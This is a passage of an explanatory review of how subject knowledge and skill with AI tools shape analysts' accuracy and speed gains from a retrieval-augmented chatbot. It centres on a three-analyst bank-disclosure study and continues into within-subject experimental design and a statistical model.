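# How Subject Knowledge and Skill with AI Tools Affect What Analysts Gain from AI

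## What counts as domain knowledge, AI-tool skill and gain?

Generative AI systems such as chatbots run on large language models, programs that learn to produce text by processing huge amounts of it. Analysts use these systems to find facts in long documents and to draft answers from them. In most experiments on office work, people do better with such a system than without it, but the benefit varies greatly from person to person. How well a person knows the subject and how well they use the AI might explain this variation. It helps to define the terms on a concrete task before testing either explanation.

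In *Efficacy of AI RAG Tools for Complex Information Extraction and Data Annotation*, Botti, Haberkorn and colleagues (2025) asked three financial analysts to answer 30 questions about a large international bank. The answers were in thousands of pages of annual reports, regulatory filings and specialised reports that the bank had published. Some questions needed only a yes or a no, while others required the analyst to sort a policy into a category or give an exact figure, such as the bank's dollar exposure to one industry.

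To answer one question, the analyst has to find the right passage, read it, interpret it against the definition in the question, check the result and record it. Even people who read well can make mistakes when interpreting. Suppose the question is whether a bank reports its financed emissions, meaning the emissions that result from its loans and investments. These make up the vast majority of a large bank's emissions, and banks were only beginning to measure them when Beltran, Bensen and colleagues (2023) reviewed their plans in *What are Large Global Banks Doing About Climate Change?* A bank that doesn't report them may still publish a full page on the emissions from its offices and business flights. An analyst who reads that page correctly but mistakes those for financed emissions will wrongly record "yes".

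Ordinary accounting figures cause the same problem. Companies report even basic figures such as revenue under their own labels, scales and scopes, which motivated the benchmark *LEDGER* (2026). Spörer (2026), in *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?*, found that both people and language models confuse one division's figures with the whole company's.

### What document retrieval takes over

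A language model's training fixes the information stored in it, so it lacks a report published last week or one that never left the client's files. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is the usual remedy. The system cuts documents into short passages and indexes them in advance, usually by storing each passage as a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings have similar numbers. It converts the question in the same way and finds the closest passages. Many systems also search for exact words, which works better for names and codes. The language model then receives the question with the chosen passages and writes an answer from them. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a system that follows these steps once, in a fixed order, cannot recover from a bad first query. In newer "agentic" systems, the model controls whether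 to search, what to search for and when to stop.

The model's answer depends heavily on the search, because the model can't interpret a relevant passage that the search fails to find. Miola, Spaccavento and colleagues (2026) collected 209 bank reports for *Enhancing Financial Question Answering*, and these average about 198,000 words each. Spörer's test system cut company reports into passages of 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and gave the model five of them per question.

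So RAG can take over finding the passage, do most of the reading and draft an interpretation. Each of these steps can fail separately. Spörer sorted 20,682 failures by twenty models, most of them current in early 2026, and traced 48.9% to retrieval and 44.7% to the model misunderstanding text it did have. When retrieval worked, the best model answered 88.4% of questions correctly, against 82.8% for human annotators who had weeks to work and instructions to double-check everything. The comparison favors the model, because the human figure includes errors in finding the passage and the model's figure does not. Still, a good model given the right page interprets it at least as well as many careful people.

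Verification, which means checking an AI answer against the documents or one's own knowledge, is harder to hand over to AI. An agentic system can run its own check, but the analyst who records the answer still has to decide how far to trust it. Experts seem to prefer to stop handing over work a little before verification. In *Augmenting Expert Cognition in the Age of Generative AI*, Siu and Fok (2025) found that experts welcomed help with repetitive searching but preferred to do the synthesis and interpretation themselves.

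### The two traits

Domain knowledge is what an analyst knows about the subject of the documents, apart from any skill with AI. In the bank task, it includes knowing what financed emissions are and which kind of report is likely to mention them.

AI-tool skill is the ability to get good answers from an AI system and to judge when to rely on them. Part of this skill is wording questions well. Tang and colleagues note that a complicated question often makes a poor search query. An analyst who pastes in a long question with all its definitions may therefore get worse passages than one who rephrases it. The other part is noticing when an answer rests on one short excerpt, and then asking again or opening the original file.

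Domain knowledge and AI-tool skill can produce the same behaviour. An analyst may distrust an answer because the figure looks far too small for a bank of that size, which is domain knowledge, or because retrieval often misses tables that run over two pages, which is AI-tool skill. *AI as Equalizer or Amplifier?* (2025) makes the strong claim that people who cannot judge the quality of an output cannot use AI effectively, however well they write prompts. If that is right, AI-tool skill does little for someone who does not know the subject. But this is an empirical claim, and testing it requires separate measures of the two traits.

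### How researchers measure them

Researchers have measured domain knowledge by quizzes, years in the job, job role and self-ratings. They have measured AI-tool skill by quizzes, self-ratings, how often a person uses AI and the results the person gets with it. The measures used for each capture different things.

Job role is the crudest measure of domain knowledge. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) recruited 20 professionals by role for a data-science task, then scored each one's expertise from a questionnaire. Two of the five product managers scored higher than four of the five data scientists. The questionnaire also makes it hard to separate subject knowledge from AI-tool skill. Its score combined years of experience, self-rated confidence, and how often people worked without AI and with it, so more frequent AI use raised a person's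 expertise score.

Years in the job, like job role, can be a poor measure of domain knowledge, because someone can work in a bank for ten years without handling a question about emissions. Frequency of AI use counts good and bad practice alike, so someone who has pasted questions into a chatbot and copied out the replies every day for two years is a frequent user, even if they have little skill.

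People's ratings of their own AI skill are only weakly related to their test scores. *Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026) pooled three studies that measured both in the same people and found a correlation of .055, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The exact figure is not very reliable, because all three studies come from one research programme and one of them carries 77% of the weight. But *How to Assess AI Literacy* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) also found weak correlations, between .07 and .24, among 288 teachers in Taiwan. It identified 43 teachers who rated themselves high and scored lower, and 59 who rated themselves low and scored about average. A study that grouped analysts by self-rating would put many people like these in the wrong group.

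Quizzes can test AI knowledge against right answers. Verí reports that a 20-question test of generative-AI knowledge predicted people's performance on AI-supported tasks better than their self-rated proficiency did. But Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) observe in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* that someone who knows that language models invent facts may still miss an invented fact under time pressure.

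That leaves results obtained with AI, which sounds like the most direct measure of all. The trouble is that the AI may have earned the score. Peh and colleagues define the "AI floor" of a question as the success rate of a person who contributes nothing and sends on the AI's answer. Call the floor *c*, and let *F* be the probability that a person can do the human part of the work. The probability of a correct answer is then

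*P* = *c* + (1 − *c*)*F*.

If the AI alone succeeds 60% of the time, a person who can never do the human part scores 60%, and one who can do it half the time scores 80%. The AI's 60% floor narrows the gap between them from 50 points to 20. Peh and colleagues also show that the floor multiplies the statistical information a question gives about the person by 1 − *c*/*P*, where *c* is the AI's success rate alone and *P* is the person's success rate with the AI. For the person at 80%, that leaves a quarter of the information.

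If a researcher infers AI-tool skill from results with AI, then "skilled users do better with AI" is true by construction. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) partly avoids this problem by estimating two abilities for each person, one for working alone and one for working with AI. The correlation between the two was .34 in the main analysis and .64 among people who had answered more questions alone. Both figures are low enough to show that ability with AI is not the same as solo ability. But to say that skill *explains* someone's gain, a researcher needs a measure of skill that does not come from the results it is meant to explain.

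### Performance and gain

Solo performance is an analyst's speed and accuracy working without AI. Gain is the same analyst's performance with AI minus solo performance. Accuracy gain is the change in the share of correct answers, in percentage points. Speed gain is the time saved, in minutes or as a percentage of the solo time.

Take two invented analysts, Ines and Tom, who each answer 30 questions alone and 30 equally hard ones with AI.

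| | Ines | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alone | 24 of 30 (80%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |
| Correct with AI | 27 of 30 (90%) | 24 of 30 (80%) |
| Accuracy gain | 10 points | 30 points |
| Time alone | 120 minutes | 300 minutes |
| Time with AI | 30 minutes | 150 minutes |
| Minutes saved | 90 | 150 |
| Share of solo time saved | 75% | 50% |

With AI, Ines is the better analyst on both counts, but Tom has gained three times as much accuracy. Ines's better results with AI don't show that she uses the tool better, since most of her lead was there before she opened it. Tom's larger gain doesn't prove that he is the more skilled user either, because Ines already had 80% right without AI and could not have gained more than 20 points. Such a limit produces a ceiling effect, a small gain that arises because solo performance was already near the top of the scale.

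Gains in speed are harder to compare. Tom saved more minutes, but Ines saved a larger share of her time, so who gained more depends on the unit. Counting questions per hour would favour Ines heavily, since she went from 15 to 60 and Tom from 6 to 12. Each unit can be useful. Minutes saved matter to whoever pays for Tom's time, and questions per hour matter if there are thousands more to get through. But a study that reports only one unit can make either slow or fast workers appear to gain more from the same data.

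It is also best to measure speed and accuracy separately, because an analyst can finish in a tenth of the time and get more answers wrong. Combining the two would require deciding how many minutes saved would make up for a wrong answer.

The difference between how well people do with AI and how much they gain from it also appears in real data. Riedl and Weidmann had 667 people answer questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with a language model. People who did well alone also tended to do well with AI, but those who did worst alone gained most, partly because the stronger performers had less room to improve.

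### Levelling or amplifying

There are two views of who should gain most from AI, and each is reasonable taken alone. On the levelling view, AI supplies what weaker analysts lack. Tom is slow and misses passages, so when the system finds them for him, he closes most of the gap with Ines, who could find them anyway. On the amplifying view, AI is only as good as the person directing it. People who know the subject or the tool pull further ahead because they are better able to ask sensible questions and notice bad answers.

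Earlier studies support both levelling and widening, and Ma and colleagues list a third group in which AI made experts slower or their work worse. *Verified, not generated* (2026), a study of AI materials in a university course, offers a way to sort these results. Levelling came from settings where the AI supplied expertise that weaker users lacked or its output was reliably good, while widening came from settings where users had to decide what to accept. The bank task has some of each. A decent system finds passages about equally well for anyone who can phrase a question. But the analyst has to decide whether a page about office emissions answers a question about financed emissions whenever the model gets this wrong. One would therefore expect levelling when most of the difficulty is in the search, and widening when most of it is in the definitions.

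The amplifying view also combines two traits that need not go together, subject knowledge and skill with AI tools. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand and Idan, 2026) reports a randomised experiment on people teaching themselves a technical subject. Skill in eliciting, filtering and verifying AI output predicted their gains, but prior knowledge did not. An employer who trusts that result would spend money on AI training. One who thinks subject knowledge is what counts would give the system to specialists first, and one who expects AI to have a levelling effect would start with the newest recruits.

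## What happened when three bank analysts worked with and without AI?

The bank task offers some help to an employer choosing between those bets, because Botti and colleagues measured both traits before the work began. Each of the three analysts took a multiple-choice quiz on the subject and on AI, then answered questions with and without a chatbot. Three people are too few to settle which bet is right, but their 494 usable answers are enough to learn a good deal about each analyst. The results of two analysts changed in opposite directions when they used the chatbot.

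### The task and the three ways of working

The four researchers worked at the Federal Reserve Board, the governing body of the US central bank, when they ran the study, which they published in July 2025. They took their questions from a dataset that Beltran and colleagues had built by hand, with 150 answers for each of 29 of the world's largest banks. Botti and colleagues used nine European banks from it, kept the same documents and definitions, and chose 30 representative questions with the earlier team's help. The documents for one bank totaled 1,000 to 2,000 pages.

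For each bank, a random-number script assigned about half the questions to be worked on with AI and the rest without it. Analyst A worked on six banks, B on three and C on four. C shared two banks with A and two with B, but A and B shared none.

Without AI, the analysts had the PDF files, the search function of a PDF reader and nothing else. With AI, they wrote one prompt per question and recorded an answer from the chatbot's first reply, without opening the documents. Botti and colleagues call this naive use, and "unchecked AI" describes it well. (Slides that Botti and colleagues showed in February 2025 allowed one follow-up question if necessary, so the early sessions may have been a little looser.)

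In the third condition, interactive use, the analysts returned to the questions they had answered with unchecked AI at least two weeks earlier, and up to three months earlier for two of them. They again wrote a prompt, but this time they could ask follow-up questions, open the documents, or accept the reply as it was.

The chatbot was an ordinary RAG system running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 language model from Anthropic. It cut the documents into passages of 2,000 characters and gave the model the 20 that best matched the prompt. If a page holds about 3,000 characters, the model received at most about 13 of the bank's 1,000 to 2,000 pages. The researchers wanted a tool that other researchers could easily set up rather than the best one available. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* gives October 28, 2025 as the model's retirement date on the company's own platforms and recommends Claude Sonnet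 5.5 in its place. The scores below therefore show what these people did with a tool that is weak by current standards.

A member of the earlier team marked every answer against the vetted dataset. Exact and substantially similar answers counted as correct, and the researchers dropped 20 unclear ones. Accuracy here therefore means agreement with the earlier team's answers, which had gone through several rounds of review. Even careful answer keys contain mistakes. Spörer checked hand-labelled answers about company reports, traced some disagreements to the human labeller, and corrected the key. Botti and colleagues left that kind of review to later work, so an analyst got no credit for a right answer where the earlier team had made a mistake. This lowers everyone's score. It would also bias the comparison against AI if the earlier team, which read without AI, made the same mistakes as other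 people who read without AI.

Some questions also dropped out. The breakdowns by difficulty, format and theme each add up to 26 questions rather than 30, and the number of answers fits 26 much better. Botti and colleagues don't explain the gap. In the interim analysis, they had set aside about 20% of the questions, those that the earlier team marked "unknown" but the analysts answered. In those cases, the chatbot had either found something the earlier team missed or made something up, but the final paper gives no separate result for them.

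### Who became more accurate

| | Analyst A | Analyst B | Analyst C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject quiz | 68.8% | 68.8% | 87.5% |
| AI quiz | 52.2% | 82.6% | 21.7% |
| Accuracy without AI | 48.6% | 33.3% | 72.9% |
| Accuracy with unchecked AI | 53.2% | 68.3% | 60.0% |
| Accuracy with interactive use | 60.3% | 75.0% | 66.7% |
| Accuracy gain, no AI to interactive use | +11.7 points | +41.7 points | −6.2 points |
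| Minutes per question without AI | 5.5 | 3.9 | 1.9 |
| Minutes with unchecked AI | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Minutes with interactive use | 1.0 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Minutes saved, no AI to interactive use | 4.5 | 2.1 | 0.7 |
| Share of solo time saved | 82% | 54% | 37% |

The analysts' accuracy gains were in the same order as their AI quiz scores. B scored highest and gained the most, A came second on both, and C scored lowest and lost a little accuracy. The subject quiz explains the gains much less well, since A and B had the same score but B gained more than three times as much.

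B's gain is remarkable partly because B did so badly alone. B got 33.3% right, the lowest solo score and not far above the 27.5% the researchers estimated for random guessing in the interim results, which covered only A and B. With the chatbot, B got 75.0% right in 1.8 minutes per question, about level with C, the strongest solo performer, who got 72.9% right in 1.9 minutes without it.

That points to a second explanation, accuracy without AI, which fits the accuracy gains as well as the AI quiz does. From least to most accurate when working alone, the analysts rank B, A, C, which is also their order from largest to smallest gain. The difference between B's and C's gains favours this explanation. B gained 48 points more than C, of which 40 came from C's higher accuracy without AI and 8 from B's higher accuracy with interactive use. So about five-sixths of the difference comes from how the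 two performed alone, before any skill with the chatbot could matter. C also had room to improve, with 27% of the answers still to get right.

The analysts diverged when they went from no AI to unchecked AI, which changed accuracy by +4.6 points for A, +35.0 for B and −12.9 for C. Going from unchecked AI to interactive use then added 7.1, 6.7 and 6.7 points. Because all three gained about the same amount in this second step, B's advantage probably didn't lie in knowing when to distrust a reply. That skill should have helped B most here, where the analysts could act on their doubts. In the first step, an analyst could show skill only by wording the single prompt well and fitting the reply to the categories in the question. B may well have been better at both, but B's lead with unchecked AI (8 points over C, 15 over A) is small enough to be chance on 41 answers.

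The 7 points that everyone gained from interactive use may not come from interaction at all, because interactive use always came last, on questions the analysts had already tried. By then they also knew the definitions, the bank and the chatbot better. Trials that switch one person between treatments face the same problem. *A Primer on Digital Health N-of-1 Studies and Single-Case Designs* (Daza, 2026) describes the usual remedy, which is to let one treatment wear off before the next begins. In a study of sleep deprivation and blood sugar, for example, participants slept normally for two nights after each short night. Here, a gap of two weeks or more may have erased the analysts' memory of particular answers, but probably not the skill they gained through practice.

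Each analyst's gain from no AI to interactive use may include several points from practice. Botti and colleagues could have measured the value of a second try by having the analysts redo some of the no-AI questions without AI, but they did not. Subtracting the practice points would make C's result slightly worse and still leave B with a large gain.

### Who became faster

The time savings follow a different order. A saved 4.5 minutes per question, B saved 2.1 and C saved 0.7, and the order is the same in percentages. Ranking the analysts by their AI quiz scores would put B first. C, who knew the subject best, saved the least time, mostly because C needed under two minutes per question without AI. A was slow without AI but the fastest of the three in both AI conditions.

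B was the slowest in interactive use. Botti and colleagues suggest that B may have known less about the subject, or may have used slower, more advanced techniques that come with skill. The first explanation fits poorly with the quiz, on which A and B tied. The second is plausible. The researchers recorded how many follow-up messages each analyst sent and whether they opened the documents, but didn't publish those records by analyst, so readers can't tell whether B used the chatbot differently or just more slowly.

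The reported speed-up is also too large. Botti and colleagues report a mean of 0.3 minutes per question for unchecked AI against 4.0 minutes without AI, and they describe the tool as up to ten times faster. But they recorded every time under one minute as half a minute, so the mean cannot be below 0.5. Weighting the three analysts' own means by their number of answers gives (77 × 0.5 + 41 × 0.6 + 50 × 0.7) / 168, or about 0.6 minutes. The same calculation reproduces the published means for the other two conditions to within rounding, so the 0.3 is almost certainly a mistake.

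Unchecked AI took 0.6 minutes, about seven times faster than working alone. The interim results, which covered only A and B, showed a ninefold speed-up (from 4.90 to 0.54 minutes). Adding C, who was quick without AI, reduced it. The researchers' regression on time implies a speed-up of about five times. The proceedings of the workshop where the team presented its interim results, the Irving Fisher Committee's *Data science in central banking* (2026), reprint the paper with the 0.3 figure unchanged.

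The error carries over into the estimate of hours saved. The full dataset has 4,350 questions, which would take 290 hours without AI at 4.0 minutes each. Botti and colleagues estimate that interactive use would save 203 hours and unchecked AI 268, though the corrected mean lowers the second figure to about 248. The saving also depends heavily on who does the work. At each analyst's own pace, interactive use would save A about 326 hours, B about 152 and C about 51, with slightly worse answers for C. All of these figures are for a first attempt. The earlier team spent much longer on each question, with several levels of review and group discussion.

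The analysts timed themselves by the clock, to the nearest minute according to the paper and to the nearest 30 seconds according to the slides. That is precise enough to show that A got much faster, but too coarse for work that takes half a minute. A's mean of 0.5 minutes for unchecked AI implies that nearly all of A's answers were recorded at the minimum time, and C's saving of 0.7 minutes in interactive use is smaller than the one-minute unit given in the paper. Averaging about 50 answers helps if the rounding errors are random, but not if people tend to forget the time they spend rereading a question.

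### Which questions AI helped with

Botti and colleagues also broke down the three analysts' combined accuracy by question difficulty and type of answer required.

| | No AI | Unchecked AI | Interactive use | Gain, no AI to interactive use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low difficulty | 66.7% | 76.3% | 90.0% | +23.3 points |
| Medium difficulty | 61.3% | 69.9% | 73.0% | +11.7 points |
| High difficulty | 34.5% | 33.3% | 40.7% | +6.2 points |
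| Yes/no | 62.5% | 76.6% | 84.4% | +21.9 points |
| Category | 29.2% | 35.9% | 40.9% | +11.7 points |
| Exact figure | 65.9% | 67.5% | 76.7% | +10.8 points |

AI helped most with easy questions and yes/no questions. On the hardest third of questions, the analysts did no better with unchecked AI than alone, and interactive use added only six points. In every condition, scores were lowest on questions that required choosing a category, because the analyst had to decide whether a bank's policy met a set of detailed criteria.

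In their slides, the researchers suggest two reasons for the poor results on hard questions. These questions called for more subjective judgement, so an analyst might reasonably differ from the earlier team. They also often required evidence from many parts of the documents, which is hard to gather with a system that fetches 20 short passages once. Better retrieval would fix the second problem but do little about the first.

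The evidence for a larger gain on easy questions is weaker than the table suggests. The published percentages and totals are consistent with 24 correct answers out of 36 on easy questions without AI and 36 out of 40 with interactive use. On hard questions, they are consistent with 19 out of 55 without AI and 24 out of 59 with interactive use. The gain was about 17 percentage points larger on easy questions, with a margin of error of 25 points either way.

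The interim slides also split the results on hard questions by analyst. A's accuracy fell from 40.0% without AI to 28.6% with it, while B's rose from 15.4% to 54.5%. The researchers took this as a sign that skill with AI tools matters more on hard questions. They may be right, but B's percentages come from 2 correct answers out of 13 and 6 out of 11, so two or three different answers would have changed the results noticeably.

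The same slides show a small flaw in the random split, which the script did not balance by difficulty. B drew 13 hard questions among 27 without AI but only 11 among 36 with it. Reweighting B's solo work to the same share of hard questions as the AI work would raise B's interim solo score from 29.6% to about 34% and cut the interim gain from 40 points to about 35. The uneven draw therefore explains some of the gain, but far from all.

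In interactive use, the analysts opened the documents for 24% of easy questions, 38% of medium ones and 39% of hard ones. In a regression, neither opening the documents nor sending more messages was associated with higher accuracy. Botti and colleagues think the analysts sensibly saved these steps for questions they found hard, which would hide any benefit. That is likely, but the estimate is also so imprecise that opening the documents could have halved the odds of a correct answer or more than doubled them. In *Generative artificial intelligence in central banking*, an overview of the workshop projects that includes this one, Araujo, Bruno and colleagues conclude that people often need to verify AI answers. The bank task is not evidence for or against that advice, because the analysts chose which answers to check.

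### What three people can show

How much of this could be luck? Botti and colleagues publish percentages for each analyst rather than counts, but the whole numbers below fit every percentage and total they report. With them one can put a rough 95% confidence interval, a range of plausible true values, around each accuracy gain. If *p*₁ is the share correct out of *n*₁ answers without AI, and *p*₂ the share correct out of *n*₂ with interactive use, the interval is

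(*p*₂ − *p*₁) ± 1.96 × √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂].

| | Correct without AI | Correct with interactive use | Accuracy gain | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst A | 35 of 72 | 47 of 78 | +11.7 points | −4 to +28 |
| Analyst B | 11 of 33 | 33 of 44 | +41.7 points | +21 to +62 |
| Analyst C | 35 of 48 | 34 of 51 | −6.2 points | −24 to +12 |

B almost certainly became more accurate on questions like these. C may have lost accuracy, gained some or stayed the same. A probably gained, but the interval for A's gain extends just below zero. B also very likely gained more than C on this task, since the difference between their gains is 48 points, with an interval from about 21 to 75.

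It can be reasonable to draw a firm conclusion from even two people, because each person who answers dozens of questions both with and without AI is a small experiment. *Small is beautiful* (Smith and Little, 2018) defends this design in psychology, where many researchers treat each participant as a separate replication of the study. Counted this way, the bank task produced a clear gain in accuracy for one of the three analysts.

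The intervals account for chance variation in the questions, so they show roughly how B would do on another batch of similar questions. They don't show how a fourth analyst would do, because they don't account for chance in which people were chosen. Daza makes the same distinction in medicine, where an average over one patient's treatment periods differs from an average across patients, and researchers have to pool many single-person trials to estimate the average across patients.

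When all the answers are pooled, accuracy rose 13 points, from 52.9% without AI to 65.9% with interactive use, and the improvement was statistically significant in Botti and colleagues' regression (*p* = 0.014). If the three analysts' gains are instead treated as three observations drawn from all analysts, the average gain is about 16 points, with a 95% interval from −44 to +76. That interval is too wide to tell whether AI makes the typical analyst much better or much worse.

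The link between gains and traits is even weaker. A trait unrelated to accuracy gain would rank three people in the same order as their gains one time in six. Subject knowledge and skill with AI tools were also inversely related in this group, with C knowing the most about the subject and the least about AI. No analysis of these three could therefore separate a benefit of AI skill from a disadvantage of subject knowledge.

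The quiz scores are coarse too. They are consistent with quizzes of 16 questions on the subject and 23 on AI, and if so, C's lead in domain knowledge is only three questions. The scores also don't match the researchers' own impressions. In February 2025 the researchers described A as having some subject expertise and B as having less, but the two tied on the subject quiz.

The choice of people and banks adds to the doubt. All three analysts were volunteers from the researchers' own organisation, and volunteers may be keener on an AI tool than their colleagues. The analysts knew when they were using it, and A and B found the work much more pleasant that way, so they may have tried less hard without it. A and B had no banks in common, so some of the 30-point difference between their accuracy gains may have arisen because the chatbot handled some banks' documents better than others. C's four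 shared banks could have helped to settle this, but Botti and colleagues, who included them to check how far the analysts agreed, published no separate results for them.

Their regressions don't fill the gap, because they don't let the effect of AI differ by analyst. The accuracy regression lets the analysts start at different levels but assumes that the tool multiplies everyone's odds of a correct answer by the same amount, about 1.8 for interactive use. In the reconstructed counts, the odds rose by a factor of 1.6 for A and 6 for B, and fell by about a quarter for C. Including a separate AI effect for each analyst would have tested the study's most interesting result directly. The time regression also assumes the same effect for everyone, although interactive use made A more than five times faster and C only about one and a half times faster.

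## How is each analyst's gain measured?

Botti and colleagues could report a gain for each of the three bank analysts because each one worked both with and without the chatbot. Trials of AI at work usually observe each person in only one of these two ways. They have a between-subjects design, which randomly assigns some people to work with AI and others to work without it. As *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) explains, random assignment lets researchers treat the difference between the two groups' results as the effect of the AI.

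That effect is an average. If *Y*₁ is a person's score with AI and *Y*₀ is the same person's score without it, the average gain is the average *Y*₁ minus the average *Y*₀. Each group provides one of these averages, so researchers learn the average gain even though nobody worked both ways. They never learn any one person's gain, because that would require both of that person's scores. If the averages are 60% with AI and 50% without, everyone may have gained 10 points, or half the people may have gained 30 points while the other half lost 10.

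A between-subjects trial can still compare the average gains of pre-existing groups. Gálvez and Lombardi (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, gave 1,174 adults a business problem to solve with or without an AI assistant, and concluded that AI narrowed the performance gap between people with more and less education. Their design doesn't show how much gains vary among people with the same education.

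In a within-subjects design, each analyst works both with and without AI, and their two sets of results are compared. The main reason to use this design is to see how gains differ between analysts. Medical researchers use the same idea in crossover trials, where patients receive two treatments in turn. According to *Design, Analysis, and Reporting of Crossover Trials for Inclusion in a Meta-Analysis*, such a trial can in theory match the precision of a two-group trial with half the participants, and often with fewer, because one person's results usually vary less than different people's do. The choice of design may matter little for the average gain. Among programming studies, *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) found no significant difference in productivity effects between designs (*p* = 0.51).

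### Making the two conditions comparable

An analyst who works both with and without AI also learns, tires and remembers earlier work. A researcher repeating the bank task would have to separate these effects from the effect of AI.

If analysts could choose which questions to give the chatbot, they would probably pick those it handles well, and their measured gains would partly reflect that choice. A computer should therefore draw the AI questions at random, separately for each analyst, as Botti and colleagues' script did. Assigning the same AI questions to a whole group is enough to measure an average gain, but not one person's gain. In *Lawyering in the Age of AI*, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024) had 59 law students complete four tasks. One group used OpenAI's GPT-4 to draft a contract and a complaint, and the other used it for a section of an employee handbook and a client memo. Comparing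 the groups gives a sound average gain for each task. But a student in the first group who did better on the contract and the complaint may simply be better at drafting those than at writing the other two documents.

A later trial, *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2025), mixed the conditions more thoroughly. According to Michigan Law (2025), each of 127 law students completed two tasks without AI, two with a reasoning model and two with a legal RAG tool, and the researchers randomised the conditions across tasks and students. But two tasks per condition provide very little information about any one student.

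Random assignment can measure AI's effect only on the tasks included in the experiment. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked software developers to submit tasks from their own projects and then randomly allowed or forbade AI on each one. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, so the experiment probably missed the tasks on which AI would have helped most. A fixed list of questions prevents people from holding back tasks, but some may still refuse to take part because they would have to do half the work without AI. METR found such refusals increasingly common. It considered assigning each developer to do all their tasks either with or without AI, but expected this to make recruitment harder and detect effects less reliably.

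Chance can also put the harder questions in one condition, as happened to analyst B in the bank task. Researchers can prevent most of this by grouping the questions by difficulty and type, then randomly assigning those in each group to conditions. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026) incidentally shows that the remaining imbalance can still distort individual gains. The experiment tested whether half an hour of training helped 32 US intelligence analysts tell real photographs from AI-generated ones. One group judged image set A before training and set B afterward, and the other group did the reverse.

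Accuracy rose by about 1 point in the group that started with set A and about 10 points in the group that started with set B. The most likely reason is that set A was about 4 or 5 points easier, although the researchers had given both sets the same mix of scenes. That would hide some of the improvement in the group that took set A before the training and exaggerate it in the group that took set A afterwards. Averaging the two groups' changes cancels the difference in difficulty and gives a training effect of about 5.5 points. Kamali and colleagues report 9 points, but that is the difference between the two groups' changes, and subtracting one change from the other cancels out the training effect.

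No analyst should see the same question twice, because they may remember the answer, or at least the page it was on, which would make the second condition look better than it is. Botti and colleagues took this risk when they reused questions for interactive use. Kamali and colleagues avoided it by using two separate image sets and dropping any image an analyst recognised. Different analysts should still answer the same question under different conditions, so that researchers can find out how hard the question is with and without AI.

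If everyone works alone first, practice raises their later scores with AI and fatigue lowers them. Riedl and Weidmann had all participants answer alone first, so they used 3,056 further answers to estimate learning and fatigue separately. They found that the fixed order had, if anything, made AI's benefit look slightly smaller. Studies commonly have half the people start with AI and half without, but this corrects only the average gain. To correct one person's gain, that person has to alternate between working with AI and working alone. For example, an analyst who works in four blocks, with AI in blocks 1 and 4 and alone in blocks 2 and 3, has the same average position in both conditions, so steady improvement or tiring cancels out.

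Alternating also creates the problem of carry-over. In a drug trial, a medicine that is still working when the patient switches to a placebo makes the placebo look effective. Similarly, an analyst who has just read a chatbot's summary of a bank's climate policy knows roughly what to look for when answering the next question alone. The analyst may also keep habits formed while using the chatbot, such as reading only short excerpts. The gain from AI looks too small if carry-over helps the analyst's solo work and too large if it hurts.

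In a trial described in Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*, about 100 law students worked through a sequence of tasks on a client problem. Students who had used AI to synthesise the legal materials did substantially better on the next stage, which everyone did without AI. They may have reasoned better, or they may just have had better notes to work from.

Separate sessions, with documents from a different bank each time, prevent notes and facts from carrying over. A break of a few days may weaken habits but won't erase a useful search technique, so researchers should also test for carry-over. One way is to add each person's solo score to their score with AI, then compare the average totals of people who started with AI and people who started without it. Practice raises whichever score comes second, so it should raise both averages by about the same amount. If the averages differ by more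 than chance would explain, something has probably carried over.

Graders should not know which answers came from AI, or their opinion of AI may affect the marks. Choi and colleagues graded every piece of work without knowing who had written it, whether the student had used GPT-4 or how long it had taken. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) also recommends shuffling the answers, using graders with no other part in the study and checking how well they agree. Botti and colleagues don't say whether the person who marked the bank answers could see which condition each one came from. A grader has little discretion over yes/no answers, but more when deciding whether an answer is "substantially similar" to the right one.

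Analysts always know when they are using AI, so their expectations can still affect their effort. This problem was especially serious in *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), a study of AI help in reproducing the results of 20 scientific papers, because all five participants were also its authors. They published detailed logs of their sessions so others could check how they worked.

Logs are also the best way to measure time. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) found that people overestimate the benefits of AI on simple tasks of under five minutes. Experienced people make the same mistake. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant in METR's 2025 experiment accepted that developers could have been slower with AI while believing they were faster. The software should record when each question opens and when the analyst submits the answer, and distinguish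 active time from idle time. This distinction matters more with AI agents, which can work unattended for long stretches. Some of METR's developers found it hard to report their time because they did other tasks while an agent worked.

### A model with both traits in it

These precautions yield a fair comparison for each analyst. Testing whether domain knowledge or AI-tool skill explains the differences takes a model of every answer by every analyst. If *P* is the probability that analyst *i* answers question *j* correctly, one such model is

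log[*P*/(1 − *P*)] = *a* + *b*·AI + *c*·*K*ᵢ + *d*·*S*ᵢ + *e*·(AI × *K*ᵢ) + *f*·(AI × *S*ᵢ) + *u*ᵢ + *v*ᵢ·AI − *q*ⱼ

The left side is the log-odds of a correct answer, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. If 80% of answers are correct, that ratio is 4 to 1 and the log-odds is the natural logarithm of 4. On the right, AI is 1 when the analyst uses the tool and 0 otherwise. *K* and *S* are the analyst's scores on tests of domain knowledge and AI-tool skill, scaled so that the average analyst scores 0.

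| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *a* | How well an average analyst does alone on an average question |
| *b*·AI | How much AI helps an analyst with average knowledge and average skill |
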